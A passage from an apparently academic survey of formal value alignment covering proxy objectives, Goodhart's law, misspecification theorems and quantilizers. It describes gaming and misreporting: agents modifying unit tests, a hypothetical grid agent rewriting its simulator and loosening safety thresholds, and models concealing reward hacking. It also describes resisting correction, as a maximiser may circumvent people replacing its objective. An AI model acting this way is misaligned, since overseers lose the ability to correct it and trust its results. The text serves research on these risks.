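# Formal approaches to value alignment and their robustness to misspecified values

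## The value-alignment problem stated formally

The value-alignment problem is how to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system act on the values of the people it serves, when nobody can state those values completely or without error. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and the normative part is which values to encode and who has the right to decide. The worry goes back at least to 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people who hand their aims to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

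Researchers use the term "value alignment" loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow, and sometimes missing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 papers, argues that despite a large technical literature, the questions of what human values are and whose should count remain under-examined. A formal statement of the problem cannot answer those questions, but it does show where an answer is needed and what follows if that answer is wrong.

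### Outcomes, true values and a proxy

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a set-up general enough to cover most of the approaches. Let $X$ be the set of possible outcomes. A function $f$ gives each outcome a number for its worth to the people concerned, and represents their true values, meaning what they actually want or have reason to want. The system does not have $f$, so it pursues a proxy $g$, which is a stated or learned objective. Misspecification is any difference between the true values and what people have given the system to work with.

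The system then chooses by $g$. Cross and colleagues describe a chooser by a starting distribution $p$ over outcomes and a number $k$ for its optimising power. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, gives each outcome the probability

$$\Omega_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

At $k = 0$ the system leaves the starting distribution unchanged. As $k$ grows, probability moves towards the outcomes that $g$ scores highest. If two outcomes start out equally likely and their scores differ by half a point, the better-scoring one is about 1.6 times as likely as the other at $k = 1$ and about 148 times as likely at $k = 10$. In the limit, the system puts essentially all its probability on the highest-scoring outcomes. The degree to which a system's choices concentrate on the options that its objective scores highest is called optimisation pressure. The true values $f$ do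 not appear in the formula, so they affect what the system does only to the extent that $g$ resembles them.

Some tasks have no gap between $f$ and $g$. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), which defines the alignment problem as exactly this gap, gives mathematics as the exceptional case. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound proof checker decides success, the criterion and the desired result are the same. The paper contrasts this with driving. People want a car to drive safely and comfortably, and nobody knows how to write that down in full. Rewarding the car for imitating human drivers is an obvious substitute, but many human drivers roll through stop signs, and a system can improve its average imitation score on wide, empty roads while getting worse at rare hazards.

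### Preferences and utility

People do not carry numbers like $f(x)$ around in their heads. What they have, at least on the usual account, are preferences: they would rather have one thing than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when preferences are orderly enough to yield numbers. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles that deliver various outcomes with given probabilities, and it needs four conditions:

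- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.

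If all four hold, a utility function can assign each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted the probabilities as objective chances. Later theories often use the person's own degrees of belief instead.

The proof also shows how to measure utilities. Suppose someone prefers a month abroad to a week at the coast, and a week at the coast to staying home. We assign utility 1 to the month abroad and 0 to staying home. We then offer a choice between the week at the coast for certain and a gamble that yields the month abroad with probability $p$ and staying home otherwise. If the person is indifferent at $p = 0.7$, the week at the coast has utility 0.7.

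The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. A scale running from 20 to 120, with the coast at 90, describes the same preferences. Utility is unique only up to the choice of zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Changing the scale preserves the ratios between differences, so the step from home to the coast is 7/3 times the step from the coast to the month abroad on both scales.

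Multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices, but it makes their contribution to any sum of utilities ten times larger. So the theorem gives no meaning to "her gain is larger than his loss". Anyone who adds up different people's utilities needs some other basis for such interpersonal comparisons. The same problem arises even between one person and one machine. In their simplest model, Cross and colleagues stipulate that $f$ and $g$ share a calibrated scale, on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best, because otherwise the two functions could not be compared directly.

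The conditions are also hard to meet. Someone who can neither rank a career against a friendship nor call them equal violates completeness. Some philosophers also doubt that preferences are the right basis for values.

### Policies, rewards and learning from people

Most AI systems act repeatedly, so the theory needs a version of $g$ that applies over time. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error, a policy $\pi$ is a rule that says how the system behaves in each state it may find itself in. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each step: a state, an action and the state that follows. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a policy as its expected total reward,

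$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for a policy with a high $J$. The reward is then the proxy, and nothing in the search checks it against anything else.

Two methods try to learn the reward from people instead of having an engineer write it.

In inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell posed in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes a policy, usually a person's behaviour, and infers a reward function that would explain it. Many reward functions typically fit the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy, so the algorithm needs further assumptions to choose among them.

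In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank or compare a system's responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the system further with the reward model's score as the objective, which gives the system what Cross and colleagues call a partial encoding of human values.

Gabriel doubts that methods like these can encode whatever values we choose. He calls the opposing view, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add the values later, the "simple thesis". A reinforcement learner maximises a total over time. Utilitarianism has the same structure, since it holds that the right act is the one that creates the most happiness. Rights, however, rule out certain acts against a person, whatever the total. The choice of formalism may therefore already favour some moral views over others.

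### What the system should align with

The definition of true values leaves much open, because what people "actually want" can differ from what they "have reason to want". Gabriel distinguishes six things a system might align with, and each one after the first answers an objection to an earlier one.

A system that aligns with *instructions* does what the person tells it to do, but it can fail by taking the instructions too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled to collect points and never finished the race. A system that aligns with expressed *intentions* does what the person means. This requires a good grasp of language and the customs behind it, and it still fails when the intention is misinformed or malicious.

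*Revealed preferences* are those a person shows through behaviour. A machine can observe them, and economists have studied them for decades. But people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how other people should live, and people who have had little learn to want little. Emergencies are rare, so behaviour provides almost no evidence of what people would want in one. *Ideal preferences* are those the person would have if rational and informed. Using them removes many mistakes, but no one can infer the required correction from the data, and a well-informed person may still want to do harm.

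*Interests* are what is objectively good for the person, such as health, security, education and relationships. Gabriel thinks disagreement about them is fairly narrow. But stealing may be in my interest even though I am not entitled to steal, and a list of interests does not settle how to trade one person's against another's. A system that aligns with *values* does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel prefers this option because moral principles can combine the other five and cover future people and animals. It leaves open which principles to adopt and who should choose them, and he argues that the answer has to come from a fair process rather than a search for the one true moral theory.

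The choice among the six determines what counts as an error. Midas's wish, for example, misstated his interests, although it was flawless as an instruction. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that someone has to fix the target before the outcome is known. Otherwise, he argues, people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes an explanation that no observation could refute. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did severe damage, anyone judging by results would condemn the system, even though it had served everyone's intentions at the time.

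### Where misspecification enters

Even with the target settled, errors can enter in three places.

The most familiar misspecification is in the values themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model it as omission. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the objective. In their example, the designers of a content-recommendation service care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They leave the last two out of the objective because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. A correct statement of values can also become wrong later. Großmann stresses that values change, and that AI systems may themselves change the values by which people will judge them.

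A system that learns from people can go wrong at another point, in its model of how people express their values. To get from behaviour to reward, an algorithm must assume some relation between them. Skalse and Abate call this the behavioural model. The simplest one supposes that people always choose optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, supposes that they choose better options more often but make random mistakes:

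$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The person's values can be perfectly definite while the model is false. An algorithm that takes a smoker's choices as optimal will conclude that the smoker values smoking, including a smoker who has been trying to quit for years. Skalse and Abate think that a behavioural model free of all misspecification will never be realistic, since a complete one would have to solve much of psychology. They also prove that a mild error in one of its parameters, the discount rate $\gamma$, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

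Most systems serve many people, so some rule has to combine their preferences into one ranking, choice or objective. This step, called preference aggregation, can go wrong even when each person's preferences are recorded correctly. Großmann cites work by Ge and colleagues showing that standard methods of combining human preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency conditions. Developers may also apply such a rule without having chosen it, by pooling many people's rankings in one training set.

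LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws on the economics of delegation to divide the problem differently, along three axes: objectives, information and principals. Principals are the people on whose behalf a system acts or whom it affects. The objectives axis corresponds to errors in the values, and the principals axis covers the same issues as the combining rule. The information axis concerns what people can see of the system, whereas the behavioural model concerns what the system can learn about people. LaCroix argues that a system with a perfect objective may still be misaligned if nobody can monitor or verify what it does. Großmann counts false beliefs about the consequences of actions among the problems of specifying a target. It seems cleaner to treat these separately, because a system with the right values and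 the wrong facts needs better forecasts.

### What robustness means

If some misspecification is unavoidable, it matters how much harm it does. Robustness has three parts, and an approach can do well on one and badly on another.

One is the size of the loss. In the notation above, the loss at optimising power $k$ is

$$L(k) = \max_{x} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k}[f(x)],$$

the true value of the best outcome minus the true value that people can expect from a system choosing by $g$. A robust approach keeps this small when $g$ is somewhat wrong.

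The loss also changes as optimisation pressure rises. If $g$ equals $f$, more pressure drives the loss to zero, but if they differ, the loss may shrink for a while and then grow. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a learned proxy first raised and then lowered performance on the standard that the proxy stood in for. A system tested at low pressure can therefore look better than it will be when it later runs at high pressure.

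The remaining part of the problem is whether people can still correct the error. Wiener warned about machines with which nobody can effectively interfere. That condition matters because a bad objective that someone can replace next week is a smaller problem than a slightly wrong one that is permanent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include correction in their model and show that a human who regularly updates the proxy, based on the current state of the world, can gain from the machine's work even under pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves between updates. This theoretical result assumes that the human can observe that state and that the machine accepts the new objective.

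### The reservoir example

A small decision problem illustrates these terms. A water authority has to choose among three plans for a reservoir, which differ in how much they would change its current management. The farmers, the town and the fishers have a stake in the choice, and the authority has recorded what each plan is worth to each group.

| Plan | Farmers | Town | Fishers | Recorded total | True total |
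|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Moderate | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Extreme | 10 | 8 (truly 0) | 0 | 18 | 10 |

The plans are the outcomes, and the system works from the recorded numbers. One of the nine entries is wrong, because the Extreme plan is worth 0 to the town, not the recorded 8, so its true total is 10. Nothing in the recorded numbers marks that entry as different from the other eight.

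The wrong entry may come from an error in the values, if the town left out the quality of its drinking water when it stated what it wanted. It may also come from an error in the model of how people express their values, if the town stated its view correctly and the authority misread the answers. The two columns of totals also depend on a combining rule. Adding the three groups' numbers assumes that a point means the same to a farmer as to a fisher, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not establish.

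The example is constructed to illustrate how the approaches work, so it is not evidence of how often such errors occur or how large they are in practice.

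## Maximising a single fixed objective

The most direct approach to alignment is to choose one fixed objective and build a system that scores as high on it as possible. In the notation above, the designers choose $g$ once and make the optimising power $k$ as large as they can.

### The case for a single objective

Decision theory provides part of the case for maximising a single fixed objective. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, anyone whose preferences meet the four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of one function. A system that doesn't choose this way must therefore break at least one of the conditions, which can cost it money. For example, if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the option it started with.

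*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) points out that a utility function can be as complex as we like, so it can include concerns such as fairness and justice. The fact that people care about many different things is therefore not by itself an objection to maximising a single function.

Neth nevertheless thinks the theorem gives very little guidance. A system that satisfies the conditions maximises some function, but the conditions do not restrict which one, so a perfectly coherent system could still kill everyone. Adding that the system should learn our preferences does not help much either. Under the theorem's assumptions, learning a person's preferences is the same task as learning their utility function, so the designers must still construct a proxy.

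The other part of the case is that such a system could do tasks that no person knows how to do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes, however the system brought them about, and deontological if it scores actions directly. Training a system to imitate people is deontological, and it gives the system little help with such tasks. With a consequentialist objective, a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Marklund and colleagues think the great promise of highly capable AI depends on such objectives. If the objective were also complete, so that $g = f$, better optimisation would mean better results.

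Few researchers expect $g = f$ outside special cases like theorem proving. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares designing a reward function to drafting a contract. Economists have long known that contracts leave gaps because drafting is costly, people make mistakes, and some terms are too hard to enforce. The paper argues that perfect reward specification is likewise routinely impossible, and that researchers should design for a lasting difference between human and machine objectives instead of treating it as a mistake to fix. It therefore matters how a maximiser behaves when $g$ is slightly wrong.

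### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neth gives the example of a university department that uses its publication count as a proxy for research success. At first the two rise together. But the department's members have limited time, and the count doesn't reflect how original or significant a paper is, so eventually they publish many variations on the same paper, which raises the count while their research gets worse.

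A correlation between proxy and true values can fail in this way for at least two reasons. One is that people build the proxy from a limited range of cases. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that early in training a high score usually goes with good quality. Strong optimisation then moves the system towards outputs unlike those in the data used to build the proxy, where the score may track only superficial signs of quality. The other reason is scarcity. As in the department, spending more time on what the measure counts leaves less for what it ignores.

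Capability can make the problem worse. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often achieve "higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than less capable ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the objective, at the expense of what the designers wanted.

### Attributes left out of the objective

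Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a formal version of the scarcity argument. In their model, true utility rises with every attribute, but the machine's proxy objective omits some of them. Resources are limited, so a cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute, and only states with $C \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The machine moves step by step through possible states to increase the value of its proxy.

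They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the process would not have settled. The machine lowers the omitted attributes only because they use resources and add nothing to its score.

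In their content-recommendation example, true utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the service starts out with diverse content and a contented community:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
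| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy tracks utility very well for the first half of the process. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same pattern of early gains followed by a fall, and find that utility eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose.

Their main theorem shows that optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to any given level or below, however low that level is, if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This result does not depend on the algorithm the machine uses. It does require a condition called compactness, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if attributes have diminishing returns,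 meaning that each further unit adds less and less utility relative to its cost. Compactness is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind.

Neth accepts the theorem about floors but doubts that compactness explains when proxies fail. In his example, true utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, each with a floor of zero, under the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A machine that maximises the proxy, happiness alone, ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0, so true utility is about 4.25, against a possible maximum of about 6.64. This is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with utility 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with utility 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

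In another respect the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a replacement, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Together with the theorem about floors, this guarantees that a maximiser eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. The condition needs only a ranking of states as better or worse, not a numerical scale. It correctly holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). I find it easier to believe than compactness, since a world in which some important unmeasured good has fallen to its minimum would probably be worse than ours. Like the original theorem, though, the result concerns the long run and does not indicate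 how soon the decline begins.

### Errors in a proxy that omits nothing

Neth's wider objection is that these theorems cover only subset proxies, his term for proxies that count some features and ignore the rest. A proxy might instead cover every feature more crudely. For example, if true utility is a weighted sum $\alpha x + \beta y$ with unknown weights, the designers might use $x + y$. That objective includes both features, so the theorem about floors does not apply.

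Cross and colleagues study proxies of this more complete sort. They ask what could go wrong if designers could enforce a strong guarantee of similarity between $g$ and $f$ before deploying a system. Their definition of an optimiser covers the Boltzmann example and any other procedure that leaves the starting distribution unchanged at $k = 0$ and meets some further conditions. Raising $k$ never lowers the expected value of $g$. As $k$ grows without limit, the probability of scoring above any given level short of the maximum approaches 1, and the expected score approaches the maximum.

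A proxy $g$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if, for every such optimiser $\Omega$ and every starting distribution $p$ that rules nothing out,

$$\limsup_{k \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)] \le \eta.$$

Enough optimisation of $g$ brings expected true value down to $\eta$ or lower, or arbitrarily close to it. If $\eta$ is the lowest value that $f$ takes, the proxy is catastrophic without qualification. This definition is demanding because it excludes proxies that are disastrous under one optimiser but not another.

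#### Finitely many outcomes

In their simplest setting there are finitely many outcomes, and the designers can guarantee that $g$ differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of them. If $f$ is not constant and gives no outcome a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass this test exactly when

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of outcomes. A stricter test would allow no errors at all, so a single error is enough. To construct it, take the worst outcome, give it a score of 1, and leave every other score as it was.

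Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction. Two trains approach, and the system controls a switch for each. People want both trains to go straight on, because turning causes delays. If both turn, they collide.

| Setting | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

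The proxy is correct for three of the four settings, but maximising it crashes the trains. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and the designers would have to get the error rate below 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1 per cent), which means getting every setting right. If people regard some outcomes as perfect, the requirement loosens a little. A proxy then leads to catastrophe only if it is wrong about every perfect outcome as well as the worst one, so the threshold rises to the number of perfect outcomes plus one, divided by $|X|$, as long as $f$ takes at least three different values.

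The water authority's wrong entry in the reservoir example is an error of the same type. The maximiser picks Extreme because of its recorded total of 18, but the plan's true total is 10, compared with 15 for Moderate and 12 for making no change. The recorded total is catastrophic in the formal sense because it leads the maximiser to pick the plan with the lowest true total. Choosing a plan at random would yield a true total of 12.3 on average. In this example, the expected true total falls steadily as optimisation pressure increases. For a Boltzmann optimiser that starts from equal probabilities and uses the recorded totals, it is 12.1 at $k = 0.1$ and 10.2 at $k = 1$.

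#### A continuous world

One might hope that a finite world with sharp disagreements is a special case. Cross and colleagues therefore also consider a world with $n$ continuous dimensions, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. The test now samples outcomes from some probability density and requires that

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x) - f(x)| > \alpha\,\big] < \beta,$$

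so that the proxy is almost always within $\alpha$ of the truth. They prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every $f$ and for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ above zero, no matter how small.

The construction adds a thin spike to the true function at its worst point, raising the value there to 1. (The full proof makes other adjustments so that no good outcome scores as high as the spike.) The spike must have some width because $g$ has to be continuous, but it can be as narrow as we like. If it covers one billionth of the sampling probability, a test of a million random outcomes will miss it about 99.9 per cent of the time. But the maximiser concentrates on the highest score, which is at the top of the spike.

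Knowing the single worst outcome and always testing it would help the designers only a little. No proxy could then be fully catastrophic, but some would still lead to outcomes almost as bad.

#### Wrong trade-offs

The third setting answers Neth's objection most directly. In it, $f$ and $g$ depend on the same list of attributes, and $g$ rises with each of them, so the two can differ only in how they trade one attribute against another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible states is bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a true value of $\eta$ or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

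Their example is a system that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget and whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. Some objectives that increase with both attributes are still highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. Including both attributes in the objective therefore does not guarantee the compromise the owner may have expected.

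The same thing can happen with the reservoir if the authority corrects its records but then counts the farmers' points three times. The totals for No change, Moderate and Extreme become 20, 29 and 30, and the maximiser again picks Extreme. Every entry is correct and every group has a positive weight, but the weights are wrong, and so is the interpersonal comparison they express. Neth explicitly sets that problem aside. If the features stand for the well-being of different people, his model assumes that someone has already solved it.

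This result is milder than the other two, because a maximiser that counts every attribute at least ends on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can be improved without worsening another. It could reach the worst possible state only if no other state were better or worse than that one on all attributes at once, and Cross and colleagues consider sets of possibilities with such a point unnatural.

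### How much information a safe objective needs

Cross and colleagues study proxies that could exist, while Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to communicate for the system to do acceptably well on average.

In their model, the designer has a true reward function $r^*$ over outcomes and supplies a proxy $\hat{r}$ in advance, knowing nothing about the environment except what $r^*$ reveals. The system then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They define a catastrophe using two benchmarks. The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best that a policy can achieve on average if it reflects no information about the environment or about what people want. The primordial value $\bar{V}$ is what people can expect if a capable system maximises the best objective that reflects no such information.

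Maximising a random objective can perform far worse than acting at random. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two levels, so on their account the danger comes from competence rather than from random behaviour.

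Their first theorem gives a lower bound on $I(r^*; \hat{r})$, the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. If the system is to perform at least as well as $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\big).$$

The designer cannot convey more information than the message contains, so this is also a lower bound on the size of, for example, the set of human choices used to train a reward model.

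The factor on the right is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are coin flips with success probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$. The term $\bar{\sigma}$ measures how much the results of maximising an uninformed objective vary. The factor grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, which is about ten if only one outcome in a thousand is safe.

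The factor on the left involves $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, the probability that a capable system could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective must in effect contain a list of safe outcomes long enough that at least one is likely to be attainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries.

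Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and requires the code to pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The agent's designers could patch this particular flaw, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance. Each outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs that might take terabytes to specify, and the designers would have to specify millions or billions of them.

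That estimate depends heavily on its inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ of 0.001, and a one-in-a-million chance that each outcome is attainable, the right-hand factor is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits. A person who chooses between two options conveys at most one bit, so at least 4 million comparisons are needed, which is expensive but feasible. The bound reaches terabytes for each outcome only if safe outcomes are almost inconceivably rare. That may be true if we count every possible sequence of log entries, since nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

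The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Real systems generalise, and a person who dislikes one blackout will dislike another that starts a second later. Their second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but it depends on the chance of reaching some outcome in a cell rather than one particular outcome.

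Whether this helps depends on how attainability varies within a cell. Marklund and colleagues suppose that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, and grouping them gains nothing. I doubt this assumption holds for broad cells. "The grid runs normally all year" covers an enormous number of detailed histories, and a capable operator can nearly always bring about one of them, even though any particular history is almost impossible to produce on purpose. If so, the left-hand factor shrinks towards 1 and the bound becomes much weaker. Independence between cells is still a strong assumption, since people's values have far more structure than a random table of numbers. The theorems show that a safe objective is very hard to specify when knowledge about values does not generalise, but how well it generalises is an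 empirical question.

### Existence and likelihood

The proxies in these results could exist but may never arise in practice. Cross and colleagues largely accept this about their own work. They describe the thin-spike proxy as not particularly natural, and under a strong test of similarity they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a distribution over the proxies that training actually produces. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, and a function with a thin spike at its worst point is presumably less simple than one without. But this appeal to simplicity needs a further argument about how training works, because "simple" depends on the language used to describe the functions, and one can make a given function as probable or improbable as one likes by choosing the language.

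The reply is strongest against the spike and much weaker against the theorem about omitted attributes. That theorem applies to every proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others, including the most natural proxies. Recommendation services measured advertising revenue because it was easy to measure, not by an improbable accident. Wrong trade-offs are also common, since any error in the weights produces one, although most such errors are small and may do little harm. The bound of Marklund and colleagues does not depend on an unlucky choice of proxy either, and the doubts about it concern its assumptions.

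People may be unable to fix a flaw in a fixed objective later, which makes even an unlikely flaw more serious. A system that maximises $g$ can expect to score worse on $g$ if people replace $g$ with another objective, so it may score better by stopping them. Cross and colleagues fear that a maximiser could try to circumvent correction for this reason. They see more promise in designs such as quantilizers, which do not always take the top-scoring option. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably constrained system can do better than $V_0$ with very little information, and they suggest that systems should keep learning what people want after deployment.

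### Reward hacking in current models

Evidence from deployed and experimental models suggests that flaws in proxies are common and that models learn to exploit them in training. Wang and colleagues trace this to compression, meaning that a scoring method reduces many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number. Different behaviours can then get the same score. A flawed scorer may give an invented argument the same score as a valid proof, and the invented argument is often easier to produce.

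They sort the known cases into four groups. Models trained on human or AI preferences become wordy, deferential and agreeable, because raters tend to reward those traits. Models rewarded for correct final answers sometimes guess the answer and fabricate the reasoning. A sound proof checker would reject the fabricated reasoning, but a program that checks only the final answer would not. When another AI model does the scoring, the trained model can learn to exploit flaws in that scoring. Agents with access to tools sometimes change the scoring process itself. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in which agents modified unit tests to improve their results, much as the imaginary grid agent rewrites its simulator. Neth cites evidence that language models also conceal such behaviour.

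These findings count against the hope that natural proxies have no exploitable flaws, but they are weaker evidence of catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues observe that most examples of reward hacking in the earlier literature did little harm and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. Wang and colleagues are more worried, citing recent evidence that a model that learns harmless-looking shortcuts may later deceive its overseers in other tasks. They expect the damage to grow as models become more capable and act with less supervision.

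It is also unclear how closely the theorems describe present systems. Developers usually stop training early and deploy the model with its parameters frozen. Such a model is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when frozen models are safe.

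## Limiting how strongly a system optimises

Some researchers accept that the objective will stay wrong and try instead to limit the optimisation pressure behind it.

### Why a better objective may not be enough

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that even a perfectly written objective would not produce a system that satisfies it. A model of finite size may be unable to represent the best behaviour. Training usually stops short of the best solution the model can represent, often because developers deliberately end it early. And the training data are a finite, often biased sample of the situations the system will encounter. This last problem is the most serious because it changes the objective itself. A vision model that has mostly seen insects on leaves may learn to detect leaves, and then miss an insect on an unusual background.

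Maier and colleagues also point to the familiar difficulty of writing down what people want, and conclude that a system's behaviour is certain to differ somewhat from what was intended. They think the plausible default under strong optimisation is a "strong Goodhart regime", in which true value becomes negatively correlated with the proxy and may fall without bound. Milder outcomes require narrow conditions that an unknown error is unlikely to meet. Because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will start the decline, they call for a principled limit on how strongly general-purpose systems optimise.

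The claim about the default is the weakest step, because every proxy contains some error but not necessarily the damaging kind. The impossibility results for fixed objectives don't establish how common damaging errors are. Also, if nobody can locate the point at which a proxy fails, nobody can know that a given limit on optimisation lies below it. Designers therefore need a guarantee that holds wherever that point is.

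### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with such a guarantee in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution $p$ over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy $g$, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base probability, and picks one at random in proportion to their base probabilities. At $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser that chooses only among actions with nonzero base probability.

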